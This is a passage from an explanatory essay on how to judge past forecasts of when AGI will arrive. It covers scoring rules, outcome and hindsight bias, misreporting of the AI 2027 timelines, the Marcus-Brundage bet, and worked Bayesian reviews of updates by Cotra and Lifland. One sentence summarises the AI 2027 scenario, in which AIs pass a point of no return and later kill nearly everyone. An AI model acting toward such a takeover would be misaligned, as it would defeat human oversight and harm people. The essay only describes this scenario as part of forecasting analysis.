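The gap between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. When the milestone arrives, the gap is 1.15, which is the natural logarithm of 3.2. Adding the gaps over many questions is therefore the same as multiplying the likelihood ratios. The logarithmic score also penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

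The careful forecaster does better under both rules in the long run. If the true chance is 30%, that forecaster can expect an average Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and the dogmatist can expect 0.63. A careful forecaster who says 50% to seem bolder, or 10% to seem more sober, would expect 0.25. But the dogmatist may well score better on a single question.

A single question also cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. About 30% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 30% should happen, but the arrival of AGI gives each forecaster only one event, so the share can only be 0% or 100%. Even with twenty events, of which a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect six to happen, the number will fall outside the range from four to eight about one time in five by luck alone. Eight is also the number we would expect if the forecaster's "30%" events really happened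 40% of the time.

### Bold calls that came true

Forecasters often become famous for one surprising prediction that came true. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments, and economists' forecasts from a regular Wall Street Journal survey. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) relays a newspaper's account of the survey data, which covered predictions by about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. Denrell and Fang called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The economists with better records on extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

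Denrell told the Harvard Business Review in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that the analyst who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, had the worst overall record. That analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, but had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

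Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to one signal predict them often and are sometimes right, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. In an invented example, 90 of 100 forecasters are careful and foresee one extreme event in ten. The other 10 overreact, predicting extremes so often that they foresee four in ten but also raise many false alarms. When an extreme event happens, about nine careful forecasters and four overreactors will have predicted it. Overreactors are 10% of all the forecasters, but they make up 31% of those who correctly predict one extreme event and 64% of those who correctly predict two in a row.

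Denrell goes further, claiming that successful bold predictions give no information about competence and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. That is too strong as a general rule. The result in the invented example depends on the overreactors correctly predicting more extreme events than the careful forecasters do. In a field where knowledge helps people foresee extremes, the result would be reversed. The survey data also cover only three years of one economy. Denrell's remark about the Beatles is easier to accept. People who thought the band unlikely to succeed were probably being sensible, given what anyone could know at the time, and someone who predicted that the band would outsell everyone would have been right without good grounds.

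Checking the rest of a forecaster's record is the usual way to tell whether a correct prediction was lucky, but it works less well for AI than for economics. In the Wall Street Journal data, the economists closest to the conventional view were the most accurate, so those who habitually departed from it missed often. In AI, conventional forecasts have been too low for years, so a forecaster who always guessed high would by now have a good record over many questions, even without any thought behind the guesses. Checking the record still identifies a forecaster who predicted ten breakthroughs and is known for the only one that happened.

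### Looking only at the dramatic outcomes

Choosing which forecasts to examine by their outcomes makes matters worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a perfect forecaster could know and a part that was pure chance. The perfect forecaster missed by 0.64 on average. An "extremist", who added 2.5 to each perfect forecast, missed by 2.51. But when the researchers counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster missed by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16. The extremist had no extra information, but adding 2.5 moved its forecasts closer to these unusually high outcomes.

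Forecasters who understand this have a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster who predicts one loses nothing if it doesn't happen and gains great credit if it does. Forecasters who do not exaggerate can face severe punishment. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. The scientists won their acquittal only in 2015.

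For AI, the equivalent mistake is to review old forecasts in the week after a breakthrough and praise whoever named the earliest date. A review during a slow period would favor whoever named the latest. Lerch and colleagues point out that selecting cases by the forecast rather than the outcome avoids this problem. A judge can take every event to which a person gave more than an 80% chance and check what share of them happened.

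### When the judge knows less than the forecaster

So far the judge has seen only numbers and results. Baron and Hershey allow that a result can be evidence of something the forecaster knew and the judge doesn't.

Suppose an employee of an AI company announced in 2022, without giving reasons, that a certain milestone would probably arrive by 2025. An outsider thinks it equally likely that the employee had seen strong unpublished results, which would have made the milestone 80% likely, or had seen nothing special, in which case it was 20% likely. If the milestone arrives on time, the odds become 4 to 1 that the employee had seen strong results. If the employee had instead published all the data behind the announcement, the outsider could read it, and the milestone's arrival would add nothing to what the outsider knew about the employee's evidence. Results should therefore count most for forecasters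 who gave only a number and least for those who published their data. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew, as a company seeking investors might.

Hershey and Baron returned to the subject in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), whose subtitle asks when such judgment is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticized earlier research for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objected that their argument was a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An ordinary example of that fallacy is to argue that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained. The corresponding argument about decisions is that bad decisions tend to end badly, and this one ended badly, so it was probably a bad decision.

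A patient's death is evidence that the surgeon was careless, but it does not prove it. If careless surgeons lose 12% of their patients in some operation and careful surgeons lose 8%, a death multiplies the odds of carelessness by 1.5. Where one surgeon in ten is careless, the probability rises from 10% to about 14%, so the surgeon was still probably careful. People commit the fallacy when they forget how many surgeons are careful.

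### Whether hindsight bias is a bias at all

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that hindsight bias is often perfectly rational, for two reasons.

A result can help us judge a forecaster when we don't have all the evidence the forecaster had, which is close to Baron and Hershey's point. For example, a juror in a case about a derailed train never has all the evidence that a long-time railroad employee had. Evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment suggests that the employee's other evidence also pointed toward a derailment.

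Hedden's other reason applies even if the judge has all the original evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. Suppose you have raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer, but you have forgotten one step of the statistical formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. You then learn that an exposed person did get the cancer. You should become more confident that the first version was correct, although you have learned nothing new about what the data were. Similarly, people in 2020 disagreed about how far to trust a trend line in AI against arguments that the trend would soon stop. If trend lines have mostly held since then, that is some evidence that they deserved more trust in 2020 than skeptics gave them.

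Hedden argues that even a perfectly rational judge should leave room for error about what a body of evidence supports, and so can learn from the outcome. For example, someone who proves a theorem and then hears that their coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticed mistakes in 99% of people should doubt the proof, even if it is correct. The people who judge AI forecasts are not flawless reasoners, so Hedden's argument applies to them even if a flawless reasoner would already know what the evidence supports.

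How far a result should change a judge's opinion depends on how unsure the judge is about what the evidence supported. Suppose a judge thinks the evidence of 2022 is equally likely to have supported a 30% or a 60% chance of some milestone, so the judge's average estimate is 45%. If the milestone arrives, the odds move to 2 to 1 for the higher figure, and the average estimate rises to 50%. In general, the justified rise is the variance of the judge's estimate (the average squared distance from its mean) divided by its mean, which here is 0.15² / 0.45, or 5 percentage points. A judge who is less sure may move further, and one who is certain shouldn't move at all.

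By this measure, Hedden's argument may excuse some, but not all, of what psychologists have called bias. Fischhoff's students raised their guesses about other students' answers by 8.7 points after reading an ending. There were four possible endings, so the average estimate was about 25%. For the formula to justify the increase, the students must have been unsure by roughly 15 points either way and must have thought that other students' answers tracked the truth very well, which is generous but not absurd. The students who rated Baron and Hershey's gambles have no such excuse, because they knew the odds. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), a reply to Hedden, argues more broadly that psychologists have often recognized these legitimate uses of outcomes and designed their studies around them, and that ample evidence for both biases remains. Hedden calls the defense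 partial and accepts that people can shift too far, or shift for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem.

### What a written record changes

The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, inspired by Hedden's paper, extends the argument to people's memories of their own forecasts. In its example, a person might say beforehand that there is a 60% chance Joe Biden is too old to campaign effectively in 2024, and later, having come to believe he was, recall having said 70%. According to the post, this shift is rational provided the person was unsure exactly how confident they were and thinks their confidence tended to be higher for true claims than for false ones.

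The mathematics is sound. Learning that the event happened should raise your estimate of your earlier confidence if and only if you think that confidence and the truth have positive covariance, meaning that they tend to rise together. An estimate of a fixed quantity can change with new evidence. In the post's comparison, learning that a man wears large shoes should raise your estimate of his height. This answers a commenter's objection that the earlier probability is fixed, so changing it afterward must be a mistake.

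The main difficulty for the argument is that many forecasters wrote their numbers down. If the recorded forecast is 60%, there is no need to estimate what the forecaster said, and remembering 70% is an error. It also makes the forecaster look better, because it improves the Brier score for an event that happened from 0.16 to 0.09. The post concedes that people who are certain of their earlier judgment should not shift their estimate of it. Its defenders could correctly reply that the written number may not have captured the forecaster's opinion exactly, but this justifies only a small shift. If someone wrote 60% and their real opinion was equally likely to have been 55% or 65%, the formula allows a shift of about 0.4 percentage points, far less than the 10-point shift from 60% to 70%.

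The record shows that Lifland's median in January 2024 was 2038, and no later news should change anyone's belief about that. It shows much less about the evidence behind the number. Because the exact reason for choosing 2038 has been forgotten, later developments in AI are still a weak clue to whether the evidence available that month supported an earlier date.

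## Establishing what was forecast and when

To judge an old AI timeline, reviewers first need a dated statement of the forecast, the definition of the milestone, the probability or spread of probabilities, and any condition the forecaster attached, such as that no government slows AI down. They can sometimes infer a missing piece, but they should label it as their inference. *AI 2027* included all four pieces, and several newspapers still misreported its forecast.

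### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, AI agents improve steadily through 2025 and 2026, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027, and by about the end of that year AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team started the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. By February 2025, two months before publication, it had moved to 2028. He explained in a comment on Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025) that setting the story a year later would have taken a lot of work without changing its implications, and that 2027 was still his modal year. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031.

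Most of the numbers were in a separate document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The document's definition requires that the company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. AI that only wrote most of a company's code would not qualify. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates.

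| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

All of these forecasts assumed that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply problem would get in the way.

The document has changed since April 2025. Four days after publication, its authors moved the top of Lifland's range from 2050 to "after 2050". In May, Lifland revised the two models behind the forecast, moving one median from 2027 to 2029 and the other from 2028 to 2030. In December, the authors added a note about a programming bug that had shifted one model's median by about nine months. They dated each change, so a reader can still recover the original. Many web pages change without notice, and then a reviewer needs an archived copy.

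### What newspapers got wrong

The group released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, and newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its predictions. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". He had moved his forecast later, but by less than readers would have thought.

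In its January 2026 correction, the AI Futures Project named five outlets. Three had implied that the group was once confident of 2027. Four, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, had compared the old modal year with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median value. That date is neither a mode nor a median, and it can differ considerably from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The same four had also attributed to Kokotajlo the results for Lifland's inputs, which the model's website showed by default.

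Applying similar mistakes to the group's AGI forecasts shows how much such mistakes matter. Where a forecast gives only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the group does in its own records. Kokotajlo's new mode comes from Lifland's description in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old and new modes | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
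| Kokotajlo's old and new medians | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode and new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode and Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

Kokotajlo's forecast moved by between 1 and 2.5 years, depending on whether one uses the mode or the median. A reporter who confuses the two statistics, and also confuses Kokotajlo's forecasts with other people's, can make the change look like 7.5 years.

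### Whether the title invited the mistake

There is a good case that the title *AI 2027* led people to mistake the scenario's dates for its team's median forecasts, since most people who see a title never read the footnotes. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), published at the launch, presented the dates as Kokotajlo's predictions, hedged only by "if current trends hold". The scenario's first footnote said that it depicted "something like our mode" and that the team's medians were somewhat later, but gave no figures. The footnote pointed readers to *Timelines Forecast*, which omitted Kokotajlo's median because Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that paper. Even Mowshowitz, who follows AI forecasting closely, thought Kokotajlo had moved from 2027 to 2028 after publication. Lifland told AXRP that the name was "a contributing factor" in people's focus on the date, and the AI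 Futures Project admits that it did not report its old medians or new mode very prominently.

The team did disclose from the first day that its members' median forecasts were later than the scenario's timeline. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, announced it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028, said other members' medians were later, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would probably go more slowly. Kokotajlo says he also explained the difference between his median and his mode to the journalist Kevin Roose in an interview.

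Setting the story in the modal year was a reasonable choice. A step-by-step story also tends to give early dates, because it leaves out the unforeseen delays that a median has to allow for. But the team could have predicted that people would treat a year in the title as "the forecast", and could easily have printed the medians beside it. Reporters who confused Lifland's inputs with Kokotajlo's can't blame the title, since a note next to the graphs identified the inputs as Lifland's. At worst, the team communicated its forecast badly, and a reviewer should still judge Kokotajlo's forecasting by the median of 2028 that he held in April 2025.

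### Kokotajlo's medians from 2018 to 2026

The AI Futures Project's correction also listed Kokotajlo's medians back to 2018. As a bare series of years, it shows AGI rushing closer by four decades and then retreating slightly. The statements behind the years are less uniform:

| Date of forecast | Median listed | What Kokotajlo stated |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 30% chance of human–machine intelligence parity by 2040 |
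| Early 2020 | 2050 | 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Median "something like 2029", as he recalled later |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | Median of 2029 on joining OpenAI, as he recalled later |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Timelines "shortened somewhat" since 2021 |
| November 2023 | 2027 | Median for AI being able to do 99% of fully remote jobs |
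| February 2024 | 2027 | About 50% chance of AGI within three years |
| January 2025 | 2027 | Median for AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Median for AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Median for AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | "Around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

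Kokotajlo raised his probability of AGI by 2040 from 30% in 2018 to 40% in 2020, but he never stated the medians of 2070 and 2050 attributed to him. Lifland, who compiled the list, estimated them from those probabilities and marked both with a "maybe". Other medians would fit the probabilities equally well. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any year that began without it, the 2018 median would be in the early 2060s and the 2020 median in the late 2040s, a shift of about 14 years rather than Lifland's 20. If Kokotajlo had thought AGI would probably never arrive, he would have had no median.

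The fastest drop in the list, from 2050 to 2030, happened within 2020, at the point where the milestone changes. A point of no return is roughly the moment after which people can no longer change how things turn out, and it need not coincide with AGI. In *AI 2027*, by Lifland's account, it comes in late 2027, and the AIs wait until 2030 to kill nearly everyone. Someone could also think that political decisions will settle the outcome before AGI exists. The list therefore doesn't show how far Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast in the year GPT-3 came out, an update many people would like to judge.

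The 2029 figures for 2021 and early 2022 are about AGI, but he gave them from memory. He seems to have written down the first around December 2022, more than a year after the forecast it describes. Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their numbers after far less time. Two entries in the list also give different dates for when he joined OpenAI, early 2022 and late 2022, which makes it less clear when he moved his forecast from 2029 to 2027.

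The list still supports some firm conclusions. In 2018 Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably not arrive by 2040, and by the end of 2022 he thought it would probably arrive within about five years. Differences in definition or errors of memory could not plausibly explain a change that large. Most entries from February 2024 on are statements about AGI that he made at the time, so they can support judgments about changes of a year or two in his forecast.

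### When the milestone or the condition changes

Lifland's forecasts can be misread in the same way. In 2020, Lifland gave a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus. The 2060 date listed for 2021 was for transformative AI, usually understood as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Reading the two dates as one series would suggest that Lifland's forecast moved 19 years later just as AI was speeding up, but the second date was for a much harder milestone.

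A change of milestone can also make a delay look shorter than it was. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025. The new model forecasts an "automated coder" instead, and Lifland's median for that was 2032. An automated coder is an easier milestone, so the delay for a superhuman coder must have been longer than the two years between these medians.

Subtracting one median from another can also give a misleading estimate of the time between two events. Lifland's medians for an automated coder and for AGI were about three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Both figures can be right, because the small chance of very long delays at each stage makes the AGI median later. Lifland gave these numbers in the AXRP interview, which was published in August 2026 but recorded months earlier, before the group's spring update. A reviewer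 who went by the publication date would attribute views to Lifland that were already out of date.

The condition attached to a forecast can also change. In August 2026, the group decided that its future forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, while some members assumed that nobody would.

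Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 without a slowdown but only 20% with one. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, so the forecaster's median is 2030. If they start reporting only the no-slowdown figure, their probability for 2030 rises to 60% and their median moves earlier, although they have not changed their mind. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to read the whole difference between the group's forecasts before and after August 2026 as an update. If governments do slow AI down, the group's later forecasts will not have failed just because the dates pass.

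### The tasks Gary Marcus set

Skeptics' forecasts need the same treatment. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, is one of the best-known critics of current AI methods. On December 30, 2024, he made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight by the end of 2027.

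| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
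| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

This is a much better record than most forecasters leave. It has a date, a threshold, a panel of judges that both sides must approve, and a rough limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Tasks that involve acting in the physical world are excluded. A task counts if AI could do it within that limit, even if nobody has tried. The two men later published clarifications. For instance, they replaced "arbitrary" proofs with 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must convert correctly.

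Some of the wording still leaves a lot to the judges' discretion. Nobel committees often award prizes decades after a discovery, so the judges will have to guess what a future committee would think.

The threshold also limits what the result can show. Brundage cannot win unless AI manages at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, because the other seven tasks are not enough. Marcus could therefore win even if AI did everything else on the list, including the expert work. That would be a fair win, but it would not show that AI had stalled. A win for Brundage would be stronger evidence about AGI, and both men agreed in advance to treat it that way.

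The bet is better evidence of Brundage's probability than of Marcus's. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which is a good bet only for someone who thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of reaching eight tasks. The same terms are good for Marcus if AI has even a 10% chance of falling short, so they fit almost any opinion he might have held. He and Brundage warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Even Brundage's 91% is a rough inference, because both men pledged to donate their money whoever wins, and the result will only decide who picks the charities.

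A crowd forecast gives some idea of which result other people expected. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters have together given Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. If Marcus wins, most of those forecasters will have expected it.

### Claims with no date or probability

Much of what people quote against skeptics is vaguer than this. The headlines listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page include one from February 2025 that reads "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI", and one from April 2026 about nine reasons why AI "isn't going to take your job (yet)". The first is about the past, so it can be true even if AGI arrives a year later, although it suggests that Marcus did not expect more scaling alone to be enough. The second rules out almost nothing because of the word "yet". Editors often write headlines, so a reviewer should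 look for the claim in the article itself.

When a forecast has no date, nearby statements can sometimes supply one. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus conceded that AI might manage some items on a list of challenges by the end of 2025, but doubted that it would manage all of them. So "not nigh" covered at least the period up to the end of 2025. Readers can't infer from this that Marcus expected AGI only after 2030, let alone after 2050.

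When there are no such clues, the reviewer may have to supply the time frame. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a critic of the technology industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu checked this against Meta's accounts, which show revenue growing by 22% in both 2024 and 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. "Dying" describes something already under way, so it is fair to expect signs of it within a couple of years, even though Zitron gave no date. But the same figures would not prove him wrong about Meta in 2040.

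A forecast needs clear terms as well as a date. After reading *AI 2027*, one skeptic wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* because they believed a prediction doesn't count unless it is public. One of its predictions is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, and people who agree on all the facts could disagree about whether that is meaningful self-improvement.

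People who expect AGI soon can also be vague. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It described AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, but gave no probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, made this prediction checkable. It took "we expect" to mean about 50%, while noting that Anthropic's other statements sounded weaker. It proposed treating the prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, other scientific work done remotely, or most remote office jobs. Redwood Research, which gave the prediction about a 6% chance, labeled these readings as its own and invited corrections. Interpreting a forecast well before its deadline is fairer than waiting until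 afterward, because nobody yet knows which side each reading will favor.

A reviewer should judge an undated claim by the weakest meaning its words clearly had, both when criticizing it and when giving credit for it. Someone who said in 2021 only that AGI was "not close" was right about 2022 but did not predict anything about 2030.

### What to write down now

A forecaster who wants a fair review later should record:

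- The date of the forecast, in a place that keeps old versions.
- The milestone, with a test for whether it has arrived and someone to decide unclear cases.
- Probabilities for several dates and for "never", with any single year labeled as a mode or a median.
- Any conditions, and the overall probability without them.
- Whose forecast it is, and how far it departs from the output of any model.
- The main evidence and arguments, and what has changed since the previous forecast.
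- Which results over the next year or two would move the forecast earlier or later.

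## Reconstructing the evidence available at the time

We can judge Lifland's 2022 median of 2050 only against what people knew in July 2022, and anyone who pieces that knowledge together today knows a great deal more. A fixed procedure helps to keep the later knowledge out:

1. Fix two dates, that of the old forecast and that of the new one. The second is the cutoff.
2. List the relevant evidence that was public by the cutoff, in the version that existed then, including evidence against the change.
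3. Mark anything the forecaster may have known privately, such as unpublished results.
4. Remove everything later, including better estimates of old quantities and later admissions of error.
5. For each remaining item, estimate how probable it was if AGI was near and how probable it was if AGI was far off.
6. Combine the estimates and compare the result with the change the forecaster made.

An article's original publication date can mislead reviewers if the article has since been revised. Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by 80,000 Hours, first appeared in March 2025, but its current version dates from October 2026 and mentions hundreds of mathematics problems that AI solved that month. A reviewer who trusted the original date would count those solutions as evidence available in early 2025.

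The fifth step is the hardest, because nobody can look up how probable a test score was "if AGI was near". The best guide is what people with short and long timelines predicted before they saw the score. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. A high score is therefore usually some evidence for the first group's view.

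### One update worked through

Suppose a forecaster in 2021 gives a 15% chance that AGI will arrive around 2030, a 35% chance that it will arrive around 2045, and a 50% chance that it will arrive around 2080. A year later, AI scores 50% on a hard mathematics test, when most people had expected it to score less than 15%.

A skeptic could argue that models often do well on new benchmarks soon after researchers start working on them, regardless of when AGI will arrive. The score would then be weak evidence about timelines, with a 12% chance of occurring if AGI was coming around 2030, 10% if around 2045 and 8% if around 2080. Someone who thinks mathematics is central to general intelligence could defend 30%, 15% and 5% for the same dates.

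Under Bayes' theorem, each new probability is the prior probability times the matching likelihood, divided by the sum of all such products. On the weak reading, the three products are 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.018, 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035 and 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.040. They add up to 0.093, so the new probability of AGI around 2030 is 0.018 / 0.093, or 19%. On the strong reading, the products are 0.045, 0.0525 and 0.025, and the probability is 37%.

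| AGI arrives around | Before | After, weak reading | After, strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 19% | 37% |
| 2045 | 35% | 38% | 43% |
| 2080 | 50% | 43% | 20% |

A forecaster who moves from 15% to 25% for 2030 is inside the range, and one who jumps to 60% is well outside it. Someone who stays at 15% is just below the range, but few people's forecasts are precise to within four points, so it would be unreasonable to fault them over one test result. Ignoring five independent results of this kind would be more serious, because even on the weak reading, together they would raise a 15% forecast to 42%.

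These percentages depend on where the forecaster started, so a reviewer can compare forecasters with different starting points by how much their odds changed. Going from 15% to 19% multiplies the odds by about 1.3, going to 37% multiplies them by 3.3, and going to 60% multiplies them by 8.5. The forecaster who went to 60% must have thought the score was 8.5 times as likely if AGI was coming around 2030 as if it wasn't.

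A reviewer can easily choose likelihoods that give the verdict they wanted. This is harder if a skeptic sets the weak reading of the evidence and a short-timeline forecaster sets the strong one before anyone does the calculation.

### Ajeya Cotra's update of August 2022

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote an influential report in 2020 on when "transformative AI" would arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. For the report, she estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain.

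In 2020, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, with a median of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised the chance by 2036 to 35% and moved her median to 2040. She calculated that her odds had gone from 15:85 to 35:65, an increase by a factor of 3.05. This meant that everything she had seen and thought of since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't.

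Her most important reason was an argument about what transformative AI would need to do. The 2020 report had assumed that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought that automating most of AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop the rest. She reasoned that if human developers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped up their field tenfold would cut that to one. Such systems also seemed cheaper to train. She had expected that learning unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do would require practice on tasks lasting hours, and these systems would not need that ability.

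She had also found that the report underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At the rate she had assumed, hardware would take about eight years to improve that much. Correcting the error moved her forecast by less than that because spending was also rising and algorithms were improving.

Other reasons were weaker. Cotra had given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would eventually work, and two years later those methods had not visibly failed. If they were never going to work, they might have had a 20% to 50% chance of visibly failing by then, so the fact that they hadn't should have raised her estimate only to between 83% and 89%.

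There was also evidence for longer timelines. Companies had found surprisingly few valuable uses for language models, and DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model suggested that large models need more training data than Cotra had assumed. One commenter on Cotra's post argued that the Chinchilla result can't lengthen timelines, because developers who learn of a more efficient way to train AI can still use the old one. Another replied that it can lengthen them in Cotra's forecasting model, which sets the AI's size by comparison with the brain and then estimates how much data an AI of that size needs.

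The table shows how a reviewer might weigh these reasons. Each figure is how many times more likely the reason would be if transformative AI comes by 2036 than if it doesn't. The figures are rough, and another careful reviewer could choose a different value for any of them.

| Reason | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research may be enough, and cheaper to achieve | 1.3 | 2.5 |
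| Computing was cheaper in 2020 than the report assumed | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Rising investment and AI itself may speed up research | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Scaling had not hit a wall | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| AI had beaten forecasts on some benchmarks | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| More data needed, and few valuable products | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| All combined | 1.3 | 6.5 |

Together, the factors would raise 15% to between 18% and 53%, so Cotra's 35% is well within the range. Without the first row, the top of the range drops to 31%, and her update is too large. The size of her update therefore depends mostly on the argument about automating AI research. A commenter challenged the weakest point of that argument, saying that AI research is often limited by computing power rather than researchers, so automating the researchers would not speed it up tenfold. Nobody could settle this in August 2022. A reviewer should judge Cotra's update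 reasonable, and should judge the same of someone who read the same post and went only to 25%.

Cotra could have thought of the main argument in 2020, and could probably have found the hardware mistake then as well. Both are reasons to criticize the 2020 forecast, but not the decision to correct it.

The milestone may also have changed. Cotra said that AI able to automate AI research felt like a "lower bar", and such AI could exist for some time before economic growth sped up tenfold. If part of the move from 2050 to 2040 came from forecasting the earlier event instead, that part was not an update.

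The dossier has to exclude ChatGPT, which came out less than four months after the post, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. This is hard because knowing about ChatGPT makes Cotra's remark about the lack of useful products look strange, although it was sensible in August 2022. The reviewer may use a commenter's reply to the remark, which said that big companies were holding back language models for fear of bad publicity, because somebody who read the post could have thought of that without knowing about ChatGPT.

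### Eli Lifland's update of July 2022

Lifland's update was smaller and relied more on test scores. In Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective*, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 rises from a little over 10% to about 20%, and the median moves from 2060 to about 2050. The odds for 2036 grew by a factor of at most 2.25.

The scores came from a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. In August 2021, forecasters there had predicted the best AI results on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022:

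| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
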